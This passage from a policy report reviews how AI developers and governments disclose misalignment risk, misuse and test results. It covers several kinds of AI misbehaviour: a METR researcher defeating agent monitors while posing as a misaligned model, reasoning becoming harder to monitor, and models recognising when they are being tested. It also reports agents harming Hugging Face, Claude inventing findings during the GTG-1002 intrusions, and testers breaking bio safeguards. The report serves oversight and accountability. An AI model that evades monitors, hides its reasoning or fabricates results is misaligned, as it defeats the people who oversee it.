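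The fifth claim has four steps. A misaligned model would probably need many attempts to cause serious harm, many of those would happen where Anthropic monitors its agents, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then respond. Detection is likely over many attempts if the attempts are independent. With an invented detection rate of 30% per attempt, for example, the chance of catching at least one of ten is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. But if the monitors miss the first attempt because they do not recognise that kind of behaviour, they will probably miss the other nine as well.

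Mowshowitz cites a set of cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions and broke into real systems in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the access to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment and notes that Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. This partly answers the objection, since the chain of reasoning mostly concerns Anthropic's internal systems, but the episode still suggests that the company can overlook a large number of similar failures for some time.

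He also objects to the list of eight pathways, because ruling out dangers that a company has thought about and prepared for is little evidence that it is safe from those it hasn't. He argues that the attack on Hugging Face in July involved mostly incidental harm by agents pursuing their own ends, which a threat model built around intentional sabotage handles poorly.

The evidence on capability is also getting weaker, because several of the clearest tests have "saturated", meaning that models score too well for the tests to show further improvement. A test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers still shows improvement. Model 2, an internal model and the most capable in the report, scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had released to selected customers. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, although Axios' *Anthropic sees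 AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company is not slowing development broadly.

Anthropic concludes that the risk is low. It had previously called it very low, and thinks its arguments "likely still support" that rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It chose the higher rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

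### What Anthropic redacts, and who reads the full text

Anthropic set out its grounds for redaction in February, in a separate report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. It removed text that would "directly increase misuse-related risk" or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. These grounds are close to the wording agreed at Seoul, but clearer. Anthropic weighs the public benefit only for commercial secrets, and it removes text that raises the risk of misuse regardless of its value to readers.

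Anthropic's April report on the model Mythos Preview dropped the word "directly". The change may be only editorial, but read literally, the new wording lets the company withhold anything that might contribute to misuse, even indirectly. That could include most descriptions of how its safeguards work.

Some redactions in the February risk report are easy to see. Its table of contents lists "[Appendix redacted]" between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights, so readers know that an appendix exists but not its subject. The appendix on weight security contains an overview and a list of notable controls in about two pages. This is a reasonable way to tell the public that protections exist without helping someone plan a theft.

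Anthropic's procedure for the April report was to give the full text to an internal Stress-Testing Team, to technical employees more broadly, and to some outside reviewers. The company asks all these reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate, which neither California nor the EU's Code of Practice requires. Their comments can embarrass Anthropic, but the company still decides what to redact.

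Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and instructed it to look for omissions, misstatements and excessive redaction in the August report's section on misalignment. The review took 24 minutes. It rated the section as candid and largely faithful, but criticized the decision to redact one incident completely. According to the review, the incident was among the most informative about the models' alignment, and Anthropic could have published it in abstract form.

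Anthropic published the model's criticism and called it fair, but left out the incident. A model's review of its developer's claims about its safety is a poor substitute for outside review, and the output included this caveat. Still, the public learned from it that Anthropic had withheld an important piece of evidence and that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the rating.

### METR's reviews

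METR, an evaluation non-profit, has done the most detailed outside work on these reports. It received an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, along with other material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though further analysis would have improved it in places. The review also described the redactions in its synopsis of Anthropic's case, giving readers a second account of what was missing. Anthropic then prepared a revised version, which METR received on 3 March. METR (2026) said it would review the report again if the published text differed materially from that draft.

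METR was much more critical of the February risk report's section on automated research. Anthropic had argued there that the catastrophic risk from research automation by Opus 4.6, or by any less capable Anthropic model, was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company had not adequately supported this claim. METR had seen non-public material, so its objection was not simply to the redactions. Anthropic's conclusion could still be right, but someone who read only the public text would have had trouble telling whether it was.

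METR (2026) published a review of that section, then updated it to take account of changes Anthropic was planning. This is roughly how a useful external check works. The reviewer sees more than the public does and publishes a disagreement, and the company revises its text. But METR cannot make the company change a rating or hold back a model.

Not every report gets such a review. Since April, version 3.2 of the policy has let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, request an external review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewer. The Trust did not request one for the August report. This is a pity, since that was the report in which the company's own staff disagreed about the main conclusion.

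METR has also tried reversing the roles, writing the report itself with information supplied by the companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that agents used inside the companies might start operating without permission. The report opens by stating that, except where METR noted otherwise, none of the companies had withheld from readers anything important to the report's conclusions. Such a statement reveals almost nothing confidential, and it is more valuable coming from METR than from a developer.

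### What changed between "very low" and "low"

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic document | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| February | Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| 24 July | System card for Opus 5 | Very low |
| 14 August | Second risk report | Low |
| September | System card for Fable 5.1 | Low |
| September | System card for Opus 5.5 | Low |

Anthropic had already changed the rating in August, before it released Opus 5.5. In both the Fable 5.1 card and the risk report, it attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. The difference between the ratings in the two Opus cards therefore reflects a general loss of confidence, rather than a measurement showing that Opus 5.5 behaves worse than Opus 5.

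Anthropic also based the July rating on a comparison with Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated very low. In the Opus 5 *System Card* (2026), the company argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and had no new worrying alignment properties. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating a long analysis for every release, but if the reference model's rating was too optimistic, the same error carries over to every model compared with it.

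The label "very low" also covers a range of risk, since Anthropic kept using it after judging that the risk had risen. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes a fuller version of the July verdict: "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

Such a rating mostly shows the direction in which the company's estimate changed. The company was less sure in August than in July that its models would not contribute to a catastrophe, and it thought the change important enough to publish. Readers cannot work out how large the change was. If "very low" meant a chance of one in 100,000 and "low" meant one in 1,000, the estimate would have risen a hundredfold, but the table would look the same if the estimate had risen only slightly, across the boundary between the two ratings. Readers also cannot compare the rating with another company's "low", which may refer to a different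 threat or period.

Anthropic (2026) describes risk reports as documents that "quantify risk", so it is fair to ask for numbers. Exact figures would risk false precision, because nobody has a good way to calculate these probabilities. A rough range, with the company's reasons for it, would still inform the public more than a changed adverb in a risk rating. It would also be useful to know in advance which rating would make Anthropic stop using a model.

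### What OpenAI publishes

In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to publish, for major releases, the scope of its tests, the results for each category of severe risk that it tracks, and its reasons for releasing the model. For models above the "High" capability threshold, it also promised to publish information about the safeguards. OpenAI may redact or summarise the results and safeguard information where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety.

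These terms give OpenAI more freedom than Anthropic has under its own. They include no test of public benefit for commercial secrets and, like California's law, do not require a company that summarises a result to say what it left out.

OpenAI's framework also has no separate category for loss of control. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI treated behaviours such as deliberately underperforming in tests or undermining safeguards as research topics, and made a weaker commitment to report on them. Readers who want to know whether OpenAI's agents stay within their limits therefore have to combine information from system cards, safety overviews and accounts of incidents.

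OpenAI acknowledged in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026, that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Current models usually write out intermediate steps before they act, and developers use software, often another model, to check these steps for signs of misconduct. If the written steps become less informative, reviewers have to judge the model mainly by its actions and may learn of a bad plan only after the model has begun to carry it out.

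OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing that its monitors now catch less, since this weakens its own case for the model. To use this disclosure, a regulator or customer needs to know how much less they catch and what the company relies on instead. OpenAI can probably publish the size of the decline, as a single figure or a comparison with the previous model. It should share the details of its other safeguards with a trusted evaluator.

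Anthropic disclosed a related problem in its August report. Its training had repeatedly allowed the grading of its models' work to influence how they wrote their reasoning. A model trained this way could learn to produce reasoning that looks good to the grader. Anthropic's first claim relies partly on its models being bad at concealing things in their reasoning, so the disclosure is more serious than its place late in a long document suggests.

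In September, OpenAI also proposed safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to go ahead. Their main advantage is that the company would have to write down, before the run, what could go wrong, which safeguards it depends on and what evidence shows that they work. A system card comes out with the model, and Anthropic's August report covers a period that had ended a month earlier. Several of the year's agent breaches happened during testing or training, before either kind of document would have been due.

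Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, where an operator submits its case to a regulator that can reject it. If OpenAI writes, reviews and approves its own, doing so might improve its engineering but would add little to accountability in Bovens's sense. That accountability depends largely on whether an outsider can read the whole safety case before the run starts, and on what happens if the outsider is not persuaded.

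### How far the reports count as evidence

All these documents have the same basic weakness, which is that the developer chooses the tests, runs them, interprets the results and awards the rating, while having a large financial interest in the outcome. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research organisation Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the card. Some depended on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. Simula found similar practices across the industry, but also found that Anthropic's card gave more information than OpenAI's and Google's about how models compare and whether test questions had leaked into training data.

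A company can also be mistaken in good faith. In August, Anthropic admitted that its February report had overlooked the platforms contractors use to give feedback on its models. Its blocking filters for biological weapons had been off on those platforms for months. It now rates the risk its models posed in February as low rather than very low, and thinks it more likely that similar problems remain undiscovered. The error concerned misuse, but the same people use the same methods to assess misalignment. Nobody outside the company could have found the gap by reading the February report.

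It is hard to hold this correction against Anthropic, which could have kept quiet. Mowshowitz, who was sceptical of the reports at first, now thinks they contain a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. His examples include a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour, and unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says it publishes such failures partly so that other developers will check for them. Candour about known mistakes makes a report more believable, but it is weaker support for the conclusion that there are no serious unknown ones.

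Models' ability to tell a test from real use is a harder problem, because even an honest author with plenty of time might not solve it. Anthropic argues that this ability only partly undermines its assessments. When it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, their misbehaviour was not subtle, so it expects its tests would expose similar behaviour that arose by accident. It also monitors how its staff use a model for real tasks inside the company before release.

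The experiments show that the tests can detect misalignment of the kind the researchers created, but they cannot show that accidental misalignment would be equally obvious. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic became less confident that it would be. Mowshowitz argues that a model's ability to recognise tests matters most when the model is dangerously misaligned, because such a model has the most reason to behave differently when tested. Monitored internal use is therefore better evidence, provided that the monitoring works and somebody reads the alerts.

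### When the company rewrites its policy

A rating only has consequences if some rule connects it to a decision. The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, made that connection explicit. It set capability levels and the safeguards each would need, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* records that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, as announced in Anthropic (2026), no longer includes that unilateral commitment.

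Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while its competitors carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, which could make the world less safe. This argument has some force, but it also applied in 2023, when Anthropic had competitors and made the promise anyway. The more plausible justification is that Anthropic had expected other companies or governments to adopt similar limits, and they did not.

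Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He describes the new policy as flexible by design, so readers can learn less from its exact wording about what Anthropic will do. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. But every company already has that freedom, so stating it gives outsiders no commitment to hold Anthropic to.

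Small changes to a developer's policy can matter as much as large ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force in August, lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July on its contents page. One revision changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons from whether a model could "significantly help" the relevant people to whether it could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, Anthropic reported that its models might provide significant uplift to such people but did not meet the new threshold. It would at least have been much harder for Anthropic to say that they did not meet the old one.

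The company argues that it learns, and that a policy nobody can correct would have to be either vague or wrong. It publishes each version, with a marked-up comparison for most of them. This is better than the unexplained revisions that Stelling and colleagues found elsewhere. The company could improve on this by assessing each new model against both the old and the new threshold for some months after a change. Readers would then know whether a model had passed only because the threshold had changed.

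### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators can look for evidence that the company did not think to include in its report, which is the main thing that reviewers of a finished report cannot do.

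A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's agents for severe misbehaviour (METR, 2026). Acting in place of a misaligned model, the researcher defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. METR nevertheless judged that current models would find this very hard, because monitors with access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

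Anthropic could have described its monitoring at much greater length without reporting this result, and METR published it without disclosing a method. The result also makes OpenAI's admission about Astra look more serious, because METR's reassurance depends on models writing down their plans in a form that monitors can read, and OpenAI reports that this is becoming less reliable.

It is unclear how far either company has carried out its pledge. The value of each pledge will depend on whether evaluators can choose what to examine, see a model before the company starts using it internally, and publish findings the company dislikes. Even an evaluator who was free to publish could only warn the public about a dangerous training run, and would need a regulator or a court to stop it.

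## Developers' reports on misuse of their models

Developers estimate the risk of losing control of a model largely from tests. They have firmer evidence on misuse, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can record what people ask it to do. Developers use these records to publish case studies of groups they have caught misusing their models, usually called threat reports, and some also use them to publish regular statistics. Neither provides much information about models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer does not see how people use those copies.

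### How a developer finds misuse

Detection usually starts with a classifier, a program that flags suspicious requests or conversations. Misuse is often hard to recognize from a single request. In the espionage campaign described below, the attackers divided their work into technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and told the model that they worked for cybersecurity firms. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), their sustained activity eventually led to their detection.

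Investigators then look for links between accounts, because one group may control thousands. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts through which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI accessed Anthropic's models. Once investigators understand a group, the company bans its accounts and may inform victims, other companies or the police.

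| Step | Records it leaves | What a developer could publish |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier flags activity | Flags, and reviewers' verdicts on them | Flags by category, and the share that reviewers confirm |
| Investigators link accounts | A map of accounts, servers and methods | The number of groups, case studies, technical traces |
| The company bans accounts | Bans, appeals and reversals | Totals for each, by reason |
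| The company shares its findings | Notices to victims, companies and police | The number of notices, and how long they took |

Most of the data developers publish falls in the middle two rows of the table. Anthropic counts bans and appeals, while OpenAI has counted groups. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Apart from reports of child sexual abuse, neither company's main statistics page covers the first or last row, so readers cannot tell how often the classifiers are wrong or how many victims the companies contact.

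### Anthropic's report on GTG-1002

Anthropic published its account of the espionage campaign on 13 November 2025. In mid-September it had detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' systems. It labelled the group GTG-1002 and judged that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

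The attackers connected Claude to ordinary, freely available hacking tools. A person chose a target, and Claude mapped its network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. After a person approved the break-in, Claude collected passwords, tried them on other systems and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. People also decided which data to keep. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention.

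The evidence for that percentage is weak. Anthropic cites request rates of several operations a second, too fast for a person typing. This shows automation, but ordinary scanning software is just as fast, so the speed does not show that the model was deciding what to do next. The report also includes two timelines. In one, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw while a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In the other, Claude spends two to six hours extracting a database while a person spends five to twenty minutes on the task. On these figures, people contributed at most about 14% of the working time, which is roughly consistent with the estimate. But Anthropic does not explain whether its percentage measures time, actions or something else, and a person can make the most important decisions, such as picking the target and approving the break-in, in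 a few minutes.

Anthropic's account is more believable because the company admits that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work. The attackers therefore had to check its results.

Anthropic informed the people who could act before it informed the public. In the ten days after detecting the campaign, it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It also told industry partners. It published its report about two months after detection. This order was sensible, but Anthropic does not identify the authorities or say how many of the 30 targets it warned. California's incident rules were not yet in force and would probably not have covered the campaign.

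Anthropic's report omits the victims' names, the specific software flaws, the number of banned accounts and the evidence for blaming China. It also omits indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as server addresses, that defenders can search for in their own records. Anthropic neither lists nor explains these omissions in the report. Victims have an obvious interest in staying anonymous, but the missing evidence on China is harder to excuse, because readers must take a serious accusation against a government on trust.

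### What security researchers made of it

Critics complained that they could not check the report or use it. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, wrote that the techniques were all off the shelf, that defenders could already detect them, and that the report contained nothing "in terms of actionable intelligence". Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to make them public. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, shared some of the concerns about transparency but credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks.

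Klein's reply is a good answer for organisations with such an agreement. A chemical company without one, in an industry the group had targeted, got a description of the attack but no way to find out whether it had also been a victim.

heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that other experts doubted the attack was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accusing Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic's report does not mention open models or ask for regulation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in its recommendation that security teams use AI for defence, but that does not show whether the attack happened as described.

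Anthropic provided more detail in June 2026. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched GTG-1002's behaviour to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by MITRE. They counted 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers used, and concluded that the group stood out because its software let Claude chain the steps together. They thus partly conceded Beaumont's point that the techniques were ordinary, but also explained why Anthropic considered the attack new. Their analysis is useful, but it does not corroborate the original claims because it comes from the same company and relies on the same records.

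### The threat reports of 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report is much easier to use. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise. For a network of fake dating apps, for example, the report lists a server address, web domains and app names. Anyone who runs a network can search for these without an agreement.

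Outsiders can also check part of one espionage case. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to reach people connected with Ukraine, and notes that Microsoft had published its own report on the same method in July. A report from a company with different records can corroborate Anthropic's account more than a second report from Anthropic could.

The report is most precise about misuse that harms Anthropic. In it, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI companies of using Claude's answers without permission to train their own models, and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. These companies compete with Anthropic, so the accusations deserve outside scrutiny. The figures show that Anthropic can measure the volume of a particular kind of misuse over a fixed period, at least when the traffic is this heavy.

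Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, apart from one case of such copying. The company credits strong safeguards for the lack of hacking cases. Restricted access to Mythos and undetected misuse could also explain part of the result.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the February edition of its threat report, mainly covers romance scams, fake legal services and covert influence operations. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reproduces one piece of OpenAI's evidence, which shows posts from six X accounts that match comments generated by a ChatGPT account. Outsiders can see the posts, but only OpenAI can see the ChatGPT account's activity. Influence operations are easier to document in this way than espionage because their output is meant to be public.

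OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), a summary of the same report, points out that a group may use different companies' models at different stages of its work, so each developer sees only part of that work. The operators of the dating apps used other developers' models alongside Claude, and Anthropic shared its findings with those developers.

Google can see more of an attack than a company that only has records from its own model. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Gemini, Google's model, and on the work of Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins for the victims. It describes what Google believes is the first attacker it has identified using a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google's *Read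 our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that early discovery may have prevented this. Because the findings come from several sources, readers have to check whether the attacker in each case used Gemini. Google updated its findings in November, February and May, so defenders get news sooner than they do from Anthropic's much longer report.

All three companies choose which cases to publish, so a higher number of break-ins in Anthropic's reports than in OpenAI's would not show that hackers prefer Claude. Anthropic warns that its September cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse.

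Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They selected accounts with enough detail to analyse, and scored each from 0 to 100 on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That may well be true, but it cannot be inferred from a larger share of accounts at medium risk or above in a selected sample.

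### Bans and child-safety referrals

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned in its Transparency Hub. The latest figures cover January to June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
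| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and Anthropic does not explain the increase on the page. The stated grounds for a ban had changed before that increase. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its usage policy, which sets out what people may do with its models. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) also listed its terms of service and its rules on the countries where it offers its products. The latest total could therefore include hackers, people who signed up from an unsupported country, and thousands of fake accounts belonging to one reseller. Without a breakdown by reason, readers can learn almost nothing from the total about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

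Anthropic reversed more than a tenth of the bans that users appealed in the first half of 2026, about three times the previous share. It may have made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously. The 42,000 reversals were 0.4% of all bans, but the true error rate could be considerably higher because many people who lose an account never appeal.

OpenAI publishes less about enforcement. Its *Trust & transparency* contains no count of banned accounts or of cases referred to the police. It does give the number of government requests for user data, including 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, but the authorities initiated those cases.

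Both companies do count the reports of child sexual abuse material that American law requires them to send to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). OpenAI sent 126,597 reports about 126,226 pieces of content between January and June 2026. A year earlier it sent 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces of content, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026.

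OpenAI says that it may send several reports about the same user or item, and that its total includes supplementary reports. The companies also have different numbers of users and may search differently, so their totals do not show that abuse is eight times as common on OpenAI's services. Anthropic's figures are hard to compare over time because it counted pieces of content in 2025 (613 in the first half and 5,005 in the second) and reports in 2026. Its three categories for 2026 add up to 14,825, leaving 254 reports unexplained.

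In early 2025, Anthropic detected material in one of those categories by comparing the digital fingerprints of images with a database of known ones. It later added a classifier that recognises new material, and the classifier accounted for 2,018 of the reports in the first half of 2026. Most of the increase must therefore have another cause, such as more users, more abuse or more thorough searching. Readers can work this out because the reports are separated by detection method, but they cannot do the same with the ban figures.

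### Why bans can double while misuse falls

Suppose that 10,000 accounts misuse a model in the first half of a year and the developer detects 10% of them. It bans 1,000. In the second half, its detection improves threefold, to 30%, and it bans 2,000 accounts. If it bans only accounts that really misuse the model, then

accounts misusing the model = bans ÷ detection rate = 2,000 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 6,700

Bans have doubled even though misuse has fallen by a third, because the detection rate has risen. If the rate had stayed at 10%, the same 2,000 bans would have meant 20,000 misusing accounts. A fall in bans would be just as ambiguous, since offenders may have learned to avoid detection.

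To interpret such a count, readers would need:

- **A denominator.** The number of active accounts would show whether misuse is becoming more common or the service is simply growing. An estimate of the number of groups would help too, since one group can hold thousands of accounts.
- **A detection rate.** Testers could imitate various kinds of misuse on ordinary accounts and count how many the system catches. Reviewers could also read a random sample of conversations that the system did not flag.
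- **False positives.** Reviewers could recheck a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed.
- **Stable categories.** Cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud and breaches of regional rules need separate totals. When a definition changes, the developer should publish one period under both the old and the new definition.

The detection rate is the hardest figure to estimate accurately. Testers can only imitate misuse they have thought of, and biological weapons cases are so rare that a random sample of conversations may contain none. A range with an explanation of the method would still be far better than no estimate. The developer could give exact rates to a regulator and publish only a broad trend, so that offenders do not learn which activities it detects least often.

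Getting developers to report misuse in stable categories is mainly a matter of requiring them to. The EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, already requires fixed templates, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that the company has completed them for the services the law covers. A similar template for severe misuse would let readers compare developers.

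### Privacy, live investigations and warning the offender

Like the test results discussed earlier, misuse reports can contain instructions useful to attackers. Developers also have reasons for secrecy that are specific to investigations.

The first is privacy. Conversations can expose victims and innocent users as well as offenders, and a banned user has usually not been convicted of anything. Anthropic describes two suspected members of one hacking group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and gives details of one student's internship and job applications. People who know the student might recognise them. The description helps readers judge the attribution, but developers should at least report an allegation this specific to the authorities before publishing it. Totals and descriptions of methods rarely raise this problem.

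A live investigation justifies more secrecy, though usually for a limited time. Police may want to watch a server or identify other members of a group before they scatter. The developer could agree a review date with the police and publish after that date unless they ask for an extension.

The risk of warning the offender is a weaker reason to withhold details publicly once the developer has banned the accounts. GTG-1002 could tell in September that Anthropic had noticed something, but it may not have known which of its servers Anthropic had identified. Publishing their addresses would have shown the group which ones to abandon. Sharing the addresses privately avoids this, because defenders can block or watch the servers while the group still uses them.

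Delaying publication would work badly on its own because attackers change servers often. A server address published six months late does little to stop an attack, although organisations can still use it to search old records for a break-in they missed. Delayed publication works best after restricted sharing. A developer can tell victims and the authorities immediately, give indicators such as server addresses to a wide group of defenders within days, and publish them when secrecy no longer protects an investigation. National cybersecurity agencies could pass the indicators on to organisations that have no agreement with the developer.

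Developers can also publish sensitive totals after a delay and in bands. Anthropic reports US national security requests for user data this way, with a one-year delay, and gave a band of 0–99 for 2024. Developers could do the same for referrals to police over cyberattacks and biological weapons. If a band might still identify a case, they could combine several years.

Recipients of a private release can still give the public an opinion, as financial auditors do. A recipient of the GTG-1002 indicators could have publicly confirmed that it found them in its own records and said whether it agreed with the attribution to China.

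## What governments publish from their own testing: Britain, the United States and China

A government that tests frontier models itself does not have to rely on a developer's summary, and it can tell the public what it found without publishing details that would help an attacker. This is a trusted recipient's role in the argument for partial disclosure. Britain regularly publishes findings in this way. The United States has published more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones. China publishes rules and lists of registered services, but very little about how particular models perform in tests.

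### How the British institute gets its models

Britain launched the AI Safety Institute at Bletchley and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a regulator. According to Shepparton News, it receives advanced models under voluntary agreements with the major laboratories, so a developer that stopped cooperating would not break any British law.

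Under these agreements, AISI has tested models before release and with some of their protections removed. In its cyber tests, it switches off the developers' classifiers to measure what the model can do without them. The published scores therefore describe a configuration that ordinary customers cannot use. Readers would also need results with the classifiers on to judge how dangerous the product is.

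AISI also tests safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes joint attempts to break the company's protections against biological misuse, with rapid feedback so that engineers could fix the problems testers found. This work helps the public even if the results are never published, but the public then has to take the improvement on trust.

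### What AISI publishes and what it keeps back

According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute shared its results primarily within government and with AI companies for its first two years, until December 2025, by which time it had evaluated more than 30 models.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public overview of those results. It covers cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and the influence of AI on people. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes it as a summary meant to cut through hype and misinformation. One finding shows that a government can report that safeguards are improving but still fail, without revealing how to defeat them. AISI's experts broke the safeguards of every system they tested, but finding a general way round the protections against biological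 misuse took them about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

By late November 2026, AISI had not published a second edition of its December 2025 overview. In the meantime, it reported on individual models as it tested them. This gets findings out faster, but readers have to work out the trend themselves, and the overview now describes models far behind the frontier.

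AISI's 2026 output also focuses heavily on cyberattacks. Every 2026 post on its list with a frontier model's name in the title is about them, whether on request or unprompted. Its biology posts from October address general questions, such as whether filtering the training data of biological models makes them safer. Some extra caution about biology is justified, but when AISI publishes nothing about a particular model's biological capabilities, readers cannot tell whether it found something too hazardous to publish, found nothing of interest, or did not run the test. AISI could rule out the last possibility at almost no risk by stating in one line, for each model, that it had run biology tests and given the results to the developer and the government.

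### A simulated network attack, in April, May and December

AISI's most useful cyber test for following progress is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to gaining full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

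In May, AISI repeated the test with a newer version of Mythos Preview. It reported that this version finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos version was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
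| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No run |

The rise from three successes to six could be luck, since two equally capable models could easily differ by that much with only ten attempts each. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded from this that a developer can change a model considerably without renaming it, so a test result from the day of the announcement may soon be out of date. A rule that requires a report only for each "new" model depends on developers recognising when an update is substantial.

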